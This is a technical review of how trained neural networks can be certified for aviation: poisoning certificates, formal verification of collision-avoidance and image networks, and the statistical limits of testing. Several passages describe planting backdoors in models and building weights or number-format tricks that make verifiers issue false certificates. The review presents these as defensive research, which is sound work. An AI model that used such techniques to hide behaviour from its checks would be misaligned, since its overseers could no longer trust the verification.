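The copies were nearly unanimous on at least half of the requests, although the ensemble was wrong on a third of them. The copies all start from the same base model and see only 100 examples each, which may explain part of the agreement. Answering took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics processor because the copies ran one after another. Ghitu and Wicker note that running them in parallel would remove the delay, but that takes a lot of hardware for one answer.

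### Following the parameters through training

Abstract gradient training keeps a single network and calculates how far tampering could have moved each of its weights. The method first appeared in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). An ordinary training step changes a weight w by

new w = w − α × g

where α is the learning rate and g is the gradient, the rate at which the error grows as w increases, averaged over a batch of samples.

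Suppose a weight is 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1, and a batch of 100 samples has an average gradient of 0.2, but an attacker may have replaced five of the samples. Training limits each sample's gradient to between −1 and 1, so one replacement can move the average by at most 0.02, and five can move it by at most 0.1. The average without tampering therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the new weight lies between 0.47 and 0.49. The calculation for the next step has to allow for every starting weight in that range and for tampered samples in the next batch.

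At the end of training, each weight has a range. If every combination of weights within these ranges gives the same answer for a picture, that answer is certified. Engineers can check this with methods developed for proofs about inputs to a finished network.

Sosnin and colleagues report that the simplest version usually less than doubles the training time. However, its ranges become too wide because the calculation assumes the worst case for every weight at once, even though the five samples that do the most damage to one weight are unlikely to be the worst five for all the others. In a test with 128 data points, ten parameters and one changed label, the widths of the ranges added up to 340 with the simplest version and 15 with an exact calculation, which took 54 minutes instead of two seconds.

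Simple range arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Training has much the same problem because the old weight affects its own correction, so the ranges can only grow. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, proposes a compromise that solves each training step exactly and simplifies only between steps, which lets a range shrink again.

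In the tests, an attacker could shift every value in the training data slightly. On a standard toy problem with two interlocking half-moons of points, the new method had a certified accuracy of 81.4% for shifts of up to 0.01, compared with 71.5% and 69.0% for two earlier methods. For a two-layer network that diagnoses breast cancer, its certified accuracy was 94% for shifts of up to 0.001, compared with 83% for an earlier method, but fell to 51% for shifts of up to 0.01.

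The same calculation works for ordinary defects in data. Lorenz and colleagues trained a classifier on a health survey with 714 responses, some incomplete. Whatever the missing answers were, 95.8% of the predictions would have stayed the same. Such a result could support the learning-assurance argument that gaps in a data set don't matter, but only if the model is good enough to use. This model was right 56% of the time even when the data were assumed to be accurate.

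Solving each training step exactly requires two optimisation problems per weight, one for each end of its range, so a network with ten million weights would need 20 million at every step. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the whole of training as one problem. The solution gives the exact worst case and the attack that causes it, so developers can tell whether a weak certificate is due to a fragile model or a loose calculation. But the models tested had a single linear layer and at most 320 training samples. With 100 samples, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour only when at most five labels were changed. Earlier methods could not certify anything in these experiments.

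### Larger networks, with most of the weights trusted

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues applied the simple ranges to larger networks by fixing most of the weights in advance. In one experiment, they pre-trained a small image network to sort retinal scans into normal and abnormal, leaving out one of the diseases. They then added scans of that disease and retrained only the last layer. Each batch of 6,000 scans contained 3,000 of the new disease. If fewer than about 600 of those 3,000 were mislabeled, the retrained network was provably more accurate than before.

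Another experiment, closer to a safety-critical system, used a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. The researchers retrained its last few layers on a video with difficult lighting. They could prove a limit on the error that slightly altered steering labels might cause, but the limit loosened quickly as the alterations became more numerous or larger. In both experiments, the layers that process the image were trained on data that the proof assumes to be clean.

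When the team compared the two approaches on handwritten digits with changed labels, partition and vote always gave the stronger guarantee. It needed 3,000 networks and about 20 hours of training, whereas abstract gradient training took a few seconds. Twenty hours matters little to an applicant who trains a model once and flies it for years, but running 3,000 networks on an avionics computer would be a much bigger obstacle.

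### Three assumptions behind the proofs

All these certificates assume a limit on the tampering, which developers cannot determine by measurement. Most cap the number of altered samples, whereas Lorenz and colleagues mainly limit how far each value may shift. A dishonest supplier that delivers 5,000 pictures can alter all of them by any amount. Developers could split the data by supplier, so that each supplier influences only one network. A vote of 32 to 18 would then withstand six dishonest suppliers, however many pictures each had altered. Wang and Feizi mention a related scheme that splits data by collection time. Splitting by supplier would need reliable records of where each picture came from, and a network trained on pictures from one supplier's airports might do badly at other airports.

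The proofs also assume that the attacker can alter the data but not the training procedure. Abstract gradient training fixes the order of the samples, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate. Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seed for each network. Developers can easily break this assumption by accident, for example by adjusting the learning rate after seeing how a model performs. Tampered data may have influenced that choice, and the certificate does not account for this. The proofs do not cover an insider who can change the training code, although attestation of the code and settings would help.

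A clean base model may be the hardest of the three to establish. If the 500 copies in Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble had started from a base model with a backdoor, they might all have given the attacker's answer, and the unanimous vote would then have received the largest possible certificate. Developers can avoid this by training everything themselves, but they then lose the shared features that make small training sets workable.

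### From small images to perception

In most of the image experiments, the networks assign one label to one small picture. The airport-sign reader has to find signs within a much larger picture and draw a box around each one. Fifty networks would draw slightly different boxes around the same sign, so the developers would need a rule for when two boxes count as the same vote. A loose rule would let an attacker move the box without changing the result, while a strict one would scatter the votes and shrink the margin. Ghitu and Wicker describe the same problem with text, where votes scatter as the phrases get longer. None of the experiments described here certifies an object detector.

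Time is another constraint. If the sign reader handles ten pictures a second and runs 50 networks one after another, each network has two milliseconds per picture. Wang and Feizi saved computation by making their networks narrower, which cut the total training time for 16 networks from 5.3 hours to 2.9. Processing the test images still took up to eight times as long as with a single network.

Parameter-range methods suit small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as the Collins altitude adviser. But engineers can recompute any label for such a network with the original program, so they can catch false labels without a certificate. Certificates are needed more in image recognition, where the guarantees are much weaker. For now, their most plausible use there is to certify a limited retraining step that starts from a trusted base model, when wrong labels are the main concern.

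### Planted behaviour in a finished model

A company that buys a finished network can't use these methods, because it did not control the training. Examining the weights for a backdoor may also fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can give some kinds of model hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection will find, even with full access to the weights and training data.

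This limits what an authority can learn by measuring the deployed model, as the FAA prefers to do. Inspection may still catch careless attackers, because the result does not show that every backdoor is undetectable. The proof also depends on assumptions that cryptographers generally support with years of failed attacks rather than with proofs, so a better algorithm could overturn one of them. That would invalidate the part of the impossibility result that relies on that assumption, but it would not by itself give inspectors a working detector.

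The most direct defence is to avoid relying on inspection, for example by obtaining the data and code and repeating the training on the buyer's own computers with its own random seed. This removes the untrusted trainer but not any bad samples in the data, so the buyer would still need a poisoning certificate or a careful review of the data. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can retrain the network on trusted data to try to erase any hidden behaviour, but it will have no proof that this worked. The remaining option is to design the aircraft so that a wrong answer from the network cannot cause an accident by itself. For example, an independent check of the sign reader's output against an airport map would work whether the error came from a backdoor or from fog.

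## What can be proved about a trained network before it is used?

A frozen network is a fixed mathematical function, so developers can reason about it as well as test it. A test shows what the network does with one input. Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a stated set, usually of the form

if x ∈ D, then f(x) ∈ S

where f is the network, D is the set of inputs and S is the set of acceptable outputs. For the Collins altitude adviser, D might contain every situation in which the aircraft is close to its maximum weight, and S every altitude that such a heavy aircraft can hold. The proof needs only the finished weights. A company can therefore attempt it even for a network that it bought, and a successful proof also rules out planted behaviour that would break the property inside D.

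### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, is a very common choice for φ. A unit is "on" if the value inside the brackets is positive; otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and y must never exceed 2.5.

Interval arithmetic passes the whole range of x through the network at once. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output lies between 0 and 2, because 1 − x does. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 3. No input can push y outside these interval bounds, but they don't prove the requirement, because 3 is more than 2.5. They are too wide for the same reason as the ranges in abstract gradient training. A total of 3 would need x to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second at the same time.

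Splitting the input range at x = 0 gives a bound tight enough to prove the requirement. From −1 to 0, the first unit is off and the second gives between 1 and 2, so y lies between 1 and 2. From 0 to 1, each unit gives between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. In both cases y is at most 2. The lower bound of 0 is still loose, because both units are on between 0 and 1, which makes y = x + (1 − x) = 1. The true range over all inputs is therefore 1 to 2. Tools that carry formulas through the network instead of plain numbers can find such cancellations.

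A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, though one good bound can settle a huge number of them at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether a network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a method that quickly decided whether one exists, for every network, would also quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. The result concerns the hardest cases and does not determine how long a given network will take to verify.

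### Collision avoidance, from Reluplex to current solvers

The standard test case is aircraft collision avoidance. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is imminent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that its hand-written rules cause many nuisance alerts and that even small changes to them need extensive analysis. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of scores instead. Engineers build a probability model of encounters between aircraft, and a computer uses it to calculate a score for every possible advisory in every situation on a grid. The system then issues the advisory with the highest score.

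The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* lists the memory of a current flight management computer as 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The prototype uses 45 networks. Each has five inputs, a total of 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, five outputs (one per advisory), and about 13,000 parameters.

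Katz, Barrett and colleagues built Reluplex to check these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives each unit one variable for the value before ReLU and another for the value after, and at first allows the two values to violate the ReLU relation. It then fixes the violations one by one, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when these fixes are not enough. The team used it to prove, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

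Those proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The tools have since improved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the original ten properties, with four checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Each tool had 116 seconds per check. Three of the seven tools settled all 186, and a fourth missed only one.

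The best tools now combine the two techniques from the hand-worked example. They carry linear formulas through the network, usually on a graphics processor, and split the problem into cases wherever the resulting bounds are too loose.

Of the 186 checks, 139 ended in a proof and 47 in a counterexample, which is an input that makes a network break a property its designers had expected to hold. Engineers would want to know about these failures before the first flight, and ordinary simulation might not have found them. The counterexamples also mean that ACAS Xu has not passed formal verification, although people sometimes cite it as a neural network that has.

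### When the property is the wrong one

Even 186 proofs would not have shown that the aircraft avoid each other. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls the properties being proved "sanity checks". Each property concerns a single advisory, but whether aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond to them.

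Julian and Kochenderfer used two simplified open-source systems, HorizontalCAS (HCAS), which advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS), which advises climbs and descents. Their method starts with a set of possible encounters and uses a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give in them. It then works out every position that the aircraft could reach within the next second, given limits on how sharply they turn or accelerate, and repeats the process from those positions. If no sequence of advisories and movements brings the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, the network is safe under those limits.

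The proofs for both systems succeeded at first but failed once the limits were relaxed far enough, which shows how much they depend on their assumptions. The vertical proof assumed that the other aircraft stayed in level flight, and the horizontal proof assumed that both aircraft kept constant speeds. The proofs don't cover a pilot who reacts later than the model allows, or an intruder that turns harder. These assumptions belong in the operational design domain on the certificate, because an airline cannot see them in the network's weights.

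### Safety Nets: storing the mistakes

The vertical networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer accepted the differences in the other 5.1% of cases and proved safety directly. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) instead treated the table as the specification and corrected every deviation from it.

The DLR team trained networks on the entire table, with no separate test set, because the networks had to memorise a finite list, not generalise from a sample. They then ran the networks on every grid point and stored each point with a wrong answer, together with the correct advisory, in a lookup table. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and searches the lookup table. If the point is there, the system returns the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's output.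 The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point by construction.

The team compared different network shapes and found that three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Wider or deeper networks took more memory without reliably making fewer mistakes. The final systems were as follows:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
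| Points that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from 4 GiB | about 860 times | about 18 times |

Both systems fit into 512 MB and respond in well under a millisecond on a desktop processor, while each cycle lasts one second. The errors in VCAS take up nearly all of its memory despite their small share, because 2.23% of 36.5 million is still more than 800,000 entries, at about 280 bytes each.

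Comparing the Safety Nets with the 4 GiB ACAS Xu table overstates the reductions, because that table covers far more situations than HCAS or VCAS. According to Julian and Kochenderfer, the VCAS score table takes 1.22 GB, so the Safety Net reduces storage for VCAS by a factor of between five and six. The Safety Net also returns only the best advisory and omits the scores, which ACAS X needs when several aircraft are nearby. If the best advisory is enough, a plain list with one byte per grid point takes about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Net in each case. The DLR team estimates that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to 20 MiB, less than the list, but for HCAS the networks alone are larger than the list.

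The study shows how to make a network provably faithful to a table, but does not settle whether the network is worth using. The answer may be different at full scale, since the team estimates that each part of ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 for HCAS.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points. HCAS divides the bearing of the other aircraft into 41 values over 360 degrees, on average nine degrees apart. If there are grid points at 0 and 9 degrees, the system gives the advisory for 0 when the other aircraft is at 4 degrees and the advisory for 9 when it is at 5. Both advisories are known, but the proof does not show that they are right for 4 or 5 degrees. The original table-based systems blend the scores of neighbouring grid points and may give a different advisory.

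A proof over whole regions closes this gap. According to the DLR team, Damour and colleagues built an earlier Safety Net in 2021 by dividing the input space into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers to check that the network's advisory was acceptable everywhere inside each box. They put the boxes that failed into the lookup table. This takes much more computation than running the network once per grid point, and they restricted the check to fixed speeds and a single value of the time remaining before the conflict.

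Whichever method is used, EASA's guidance would for now exclude a collision avoider at level A or B, even if the proof were complete. The approach also needs a reference table, which the airport-sign reader doesn't have.

### Proofs about pictures

For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. It states that small changes to one particular picture c do not change its label:

if ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, then f gives x the same label as c

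Here ‖x − c‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. For the airport-sign reader, c could be a test picture of a "do not enter" sign, and the changes could make each pixel slightly lighter or darker. The property is local because it covers only inputs within ε of c, so the next picture from the camera needs its own proof.

The competition had several such benchmarks. This table shows the results of its winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, with the collision-avoidance networks for comparison.

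| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per check | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 |

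The undecided shares for photographs and transformers overstate the difficulty, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed these benchmarks and removed pictures that a basic method could verify. Size is not the only obstacle. The transformers have about a fiftieth as many parameters as the photograph networks, but they multiply their inputs with each other in ways that are harder to bound. The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to safety. These networks used a compressed format for low-cost hardware and were up to 96% accurate on German signs, yet the tool found an alteration that changed the label in nearly every check and proved robustness in none.

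A much faster method uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how quickly the gap between the network's top two scores can shrink as the picture changes. The label is safe if

gap > L × ε

Suppose a network's highest score for a picture exceeds the next highest by 2. If this gap changes by at most L = 5 times the size of any change to the picture, a change of size up to ε = 0.3 can shrink the gap by at most 1.5, so the label stays the same. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), the check took only milliseconds per picture on a laptop, which is fast enough in principle to check each picture in operation.

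As with poisoning certificates, an answer certified as robust can still be wrong. One of Murray's networks sorts events from a particle physics experiment into two classes. In exact arithmetic, the method certified 82.9% of its 500,000 test cases as robust, but only 62.7% of all test cases were both robust and correctly classified, while 20.2% were robust and misclassified.

### Randomised smoothing

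Exact methods struggle with large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all, and in return offers a guarantee that holds only with high probability. It adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. A small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes must stay where they are. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has a probability p of more than one half, no change smaller than

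R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the vote. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The votes give only an estimate of p. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label. Then p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.62. With 100 copies, p is at least 93.3% and R falls to 0.38. The 99.9% confidence applies to the vote on one picture, not to the failure rate over many flights, which needs statistical testing.

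The method works for a network of any size, but at ten pictures a second, with 1,000 copies of each, the network has to run 10,000 times every second. It also has to work well on noisy pictures, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate. R is also small. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, so a sticker that turns 20 black pixels white is a change of √20, or about 4.5, far more than the R of 0.62.

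### No complete specification for a sign

Engineers can describe every possible encounter between two aircraft with a few numbers, such as distance, heading and speed, but nobody can precisely define the set of all pictures that show a "do not enter" sign. Such a definition would largely remove the need for a trained network. Verifiers instead work with sets that are easy to describe, such as all pictures within a distance ε of a test picture. Pictures with rain, glare, a sticker on the sign or a bent sign can fall outside all of these sets.

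Researchers have tried more realistic sets of inputs. In one competition benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly between pictures. The tools did very well on it, but the movements were around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that an aircraft taxiing at ten metres per second covers in a microsecond.

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway by camera, the generator draws the view from two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. The verifier then treats the generator and controller as one network with four inputs, and six of the seven tools settled all 60 checks. This gives proofs about the aircraft's position, which is what an aviation authority cares about, instead of about pixels. But the proofs cover only the pictures the generator can draw. The verifier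 can't check whether real taxiways look like those pictures, so that has to be tested separately.

Proofs about object detectors can also overlook false detections. In a benchmark with a simplified version of YOLO, a popular detector, a picture passes if at least one predicted box still identifies the right object after the change. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 pictures. But the property would hold even if the detector also reported five objects that don't exist, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

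### The network in the proof and the network on the aircraft

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation, so even the order of a sum can matter. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from inside a network, the function x ÷ (|x| + 1). It should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 just above x = 15.

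Jia and Rinard showed early on, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. According to Murray, many leading tools still assume exact arithmetic, including all three that settled every ACAS Xu check.

The danger of false certificates seems small for honestly trained networks. Murray tested a formally verified certifier on three image networks and found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. He found none for test pictures at the usual values of ε.

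Someone who can set the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but 32-bit arithmetic loses digits of the small numbers when it adds them to the large ones. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 pictures, and for 24 of those a search found a permitted change that altered the label. The same method produced 204 and 370 false certificates on two other networks.

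Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a backdoor that depends on the computer instead of the picture. They built a sum like the one with 2⁵³ into a digit reader, so that the result depends on the number format. The network was right 98.11% of the time in one format and 0.11% in the other. They tried eight verifiers in ten set-ups, and all ten missed the backdoor. If a company verified a supplier's network in 64-bit arithmetic on a workstation and then installed it in 32-bit form on an aircraft, it would be exposed to this attack.

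Other versions reacted to the order of additions, which can differ between a CPU and a GPU, or to the number of images processed at once. Six of the ten set-ups missed a version that switched on in one of the eight environments tested. All ten missed a harder version, though it did not switch on in any of those environments.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to include rounding in the proof. Murray calculates a limit E on how far rounding can shift the scores, for every picture within ε, and requires

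gap > L × ε + E

This check rejected every false certificate that he had found, but it also lowered the share of pictures certified, from 95.7% to 95.5% on ordinary digits and from 46.1% to 18.9% on small colour photographs. Measuring the rounding errors with a more precise run before deployment raised the share for photographs to 33.0%. In 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory on small processors, the method certified nothing. It also assumes that the hardware follows the usual rounding standard, which not every system does.

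Verifying the program code instead of the abstract network should in theory cover rounding automatically. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. More than a fifth of the verdicts given were wrong, so this method is not ready for certification.

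Specialised verifiers make mistakes too. One competition benchmark contained 50 checks, each with a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found all 50. Two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, wrongly reported 12 and 18 of the properties as proved. The strict scoring gave them points for these errors because it accepted a counterexample only if it worked exactly on the organisers' machine. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the tools' totals of incorrect results rose by 12 and 18.

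An authority should therefore not accept a verifier's "proved" result on trust. Some verifiers can produce proofs that a separate, much simpler program can check. These proofs can be very long, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports methods that shorten them by 37% to 82% and add 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it still applies to an idealised network if the verifier assumed exact arithmetic.

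The remaining remedies change the network or the computer. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which can avoid floating-point rounding. If the weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the processor can hold the totals, a sum is the same in any order. Software libraries that always add in the same order are another option, although *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural network computations, notes that they run more slowly and take engineering effort.

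Szász and colleagues expect that a practical verifier will have to assume a predictable computer, whose number format, rounding and order of operations it can track step by step, though they do not offer a finished verifier. Avionics computers come closer to this than data centres do, because manufacturers already fix and document the processor and the compiled program. A proof would hold only for that processor and program, so a new processor or even a new compiler setting would require a new proof.

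## How low a failure rate can testing establish?

Proofs about image networks cover only small changes to particular pictures. For everything else, developers have to test the network to estimate how often it fails. If the airport-sign reader gets 30,000 new pictures right in a row, it may still misread the next one, but developers can put a likely upper limit on its failure rate.

### Three divided by the number of tests

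Let p be the unknown probability that the network fails on a picture drawn at random from its operating conditions. If the pictures are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

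p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Thirty thousand pictures without a failure therefore support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. A company can collect and label that many pictures, but its network has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. A network with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a rate of about one in 585,000. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 47,000 pictures to support the same claim. The company also can't repair the network halfway through and keep counting the earlier successes, because they belong to a different network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires all of a self-driving car's test miles to come from one software version.

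For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft flying continuously would need 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, and they would have to finish before approval.

### The case against testing alone

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing ten copies in parallel would take 114,000 years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

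Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could extrapolate from their debugging record. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli allowed one theoretical exception, in which a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, so the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. That exception might apply to an emergency shutdown system, but not to a camera that delivers ten pictures a second.

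Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. In this approach, an assessor starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it as test results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an assessor with no initial opinion, after seeing t₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

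t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of a billion more therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. This result relies on an admittedly rather unrealistic way of representing ignorance about the system before testing, but no other reasonable choice would close the gap of several orders of magnitude between feasible and required testing.

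Faster computers now let developers simulate far more operation than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this but pointed out that one must then ask whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit for all software, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How low a failure rate testing can establish depends on the system and the testing budget.

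Checking the answers is particularly difficult for image recognition, because people have to supply the labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail once in 1,000 pictures, which is ten times the rate allowed by a target of one in 10,000. The developers can recheck every picture on which the label and the network disagree, but they will still miss those on which both are wrong in the same way.

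### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually have some evidence about a program before testing starts. For example, the developers may have built similar products successfully or proved some of the program's properties. Bayesian reasoning can combine this evidence with the test results, which should reduce the amount of testing needed.

Littlewood and Strigini gave an example in which a system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the developers can test it for only 1,000. With one suitable prior, the assessor had to believe before the test that the chance was 45.8%, and the test raised it to 50%. Nearly all the confidence came from the assessor's initial belief, so that belief needs solid evidence.

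A good development process provides only limited evidence of this kind. Suppose a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, where success means that the product showed an extremely low failure rate in service. If the assessor had no other opinion of the method, the chance that it succeeds on the next project is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the next product still has an 8% chance of not meeting that standard. Learning assurance doesn't yet have ten comparable successes.

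In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it fails at some particular low rate. A program without faults never fails, so confidence that a program has none can support claims about periods much longer than any test. The argument might apply to a small network that engineers have checked against a reference program at every relevant input, but it is of little use for an image network known to make mistakes.

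The choice of prior can also mislead. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the assessor's choice of prior. It instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence can justify and the method assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that.

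Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a network fails at most once in 100,000 pictures, and wants 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000. The least favourable distribution puts the 80% at exactly one in 100,000 and the remaining 20% just above one in 10,000. After n pictures without a failure, the confidence is

0.8e^(−n/100,000) ÷ (0.8e^(−n/100,000) + 0.2e^(−n/10,000))

This reaches 95% confidence at about 17,300 pictures, compared with 30,000 under the simple rule. The saving is worthwhile, but a similar belief about the one-in-a-billion target would only reduce the testing required from three billion hours to 1.7 billion. An assessor who was already 94% confident would still need more than 200 million hours.

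Another option is to put a system into service gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars in which a limited early deployment contains the risk while the cars build up a record of failure-free driving. This may be a reasonable way to introduce a product, but the first approval rests on a weaker claim than the final approval.

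### How far can a measured error rate be trusted?

Most image networks make some mistakes in testing, so developers need to know how far the measured error rate may be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that holds for any error rate. If a fixed network is tested on n independent samples, then

P(|true error − measured error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

where ε is the margin. Setting the right-hand side to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, and solving for n gives

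n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²

Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many samples. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this formula to an aircraft emergency braking system. A margin of 1.2 percentage points with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong (δ) required 26,393 samples. The table uses the same δ to compare Hoeffding's inequality with the zero-failure calculation.

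| Margin, or failure rate to rule out | Samples needed under Hoeffding's inequality | Samples needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,521 | 135 |
| 1% | 38,005 | 688 |
| 0.01% | 380 million | 69,000 |
| One in a billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.9 billion |

Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests than necessary to bound the rate of rare failures, because it also has to hold for error rates near 50%, where test results vary most. It works well for showing that a component with a measured error rate of 10% has a true rate below 12%.

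The formula assumes that nobody used the test samples to choose the network. Training data violate this assumption, since training picks the weights that fit them best. A classical generalisation bound deals with this by covering every network that training could have produced. If there are k of them, the margin becomes

ε = √((ln k + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2n)

A network with a million weights of 8 bits each has 2 to the power of eight million possible settings, so ln k is about 5.5 million. With 100,000 training pictures, ε is about 5.3, or 530 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound doesn't rule out any error rate. Reducing it to one percentage point would take 28 billion pictures. Pai suggests using the simpler formula to size the training set as well as the test set, but it gives far too small a number for the training set.

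A fresh test set avoids the problem until developers use its results to choose or retrain networks. If they compare 1,000 finished networks on the same 38,005 pictures and choose the best, ln k is 6.9 and the margin grows from 1 to 1.4 percentage points. Retraining in response to the test results, as the sign reader's team did, is harder to correct for because each new network depends on the earlier scores.

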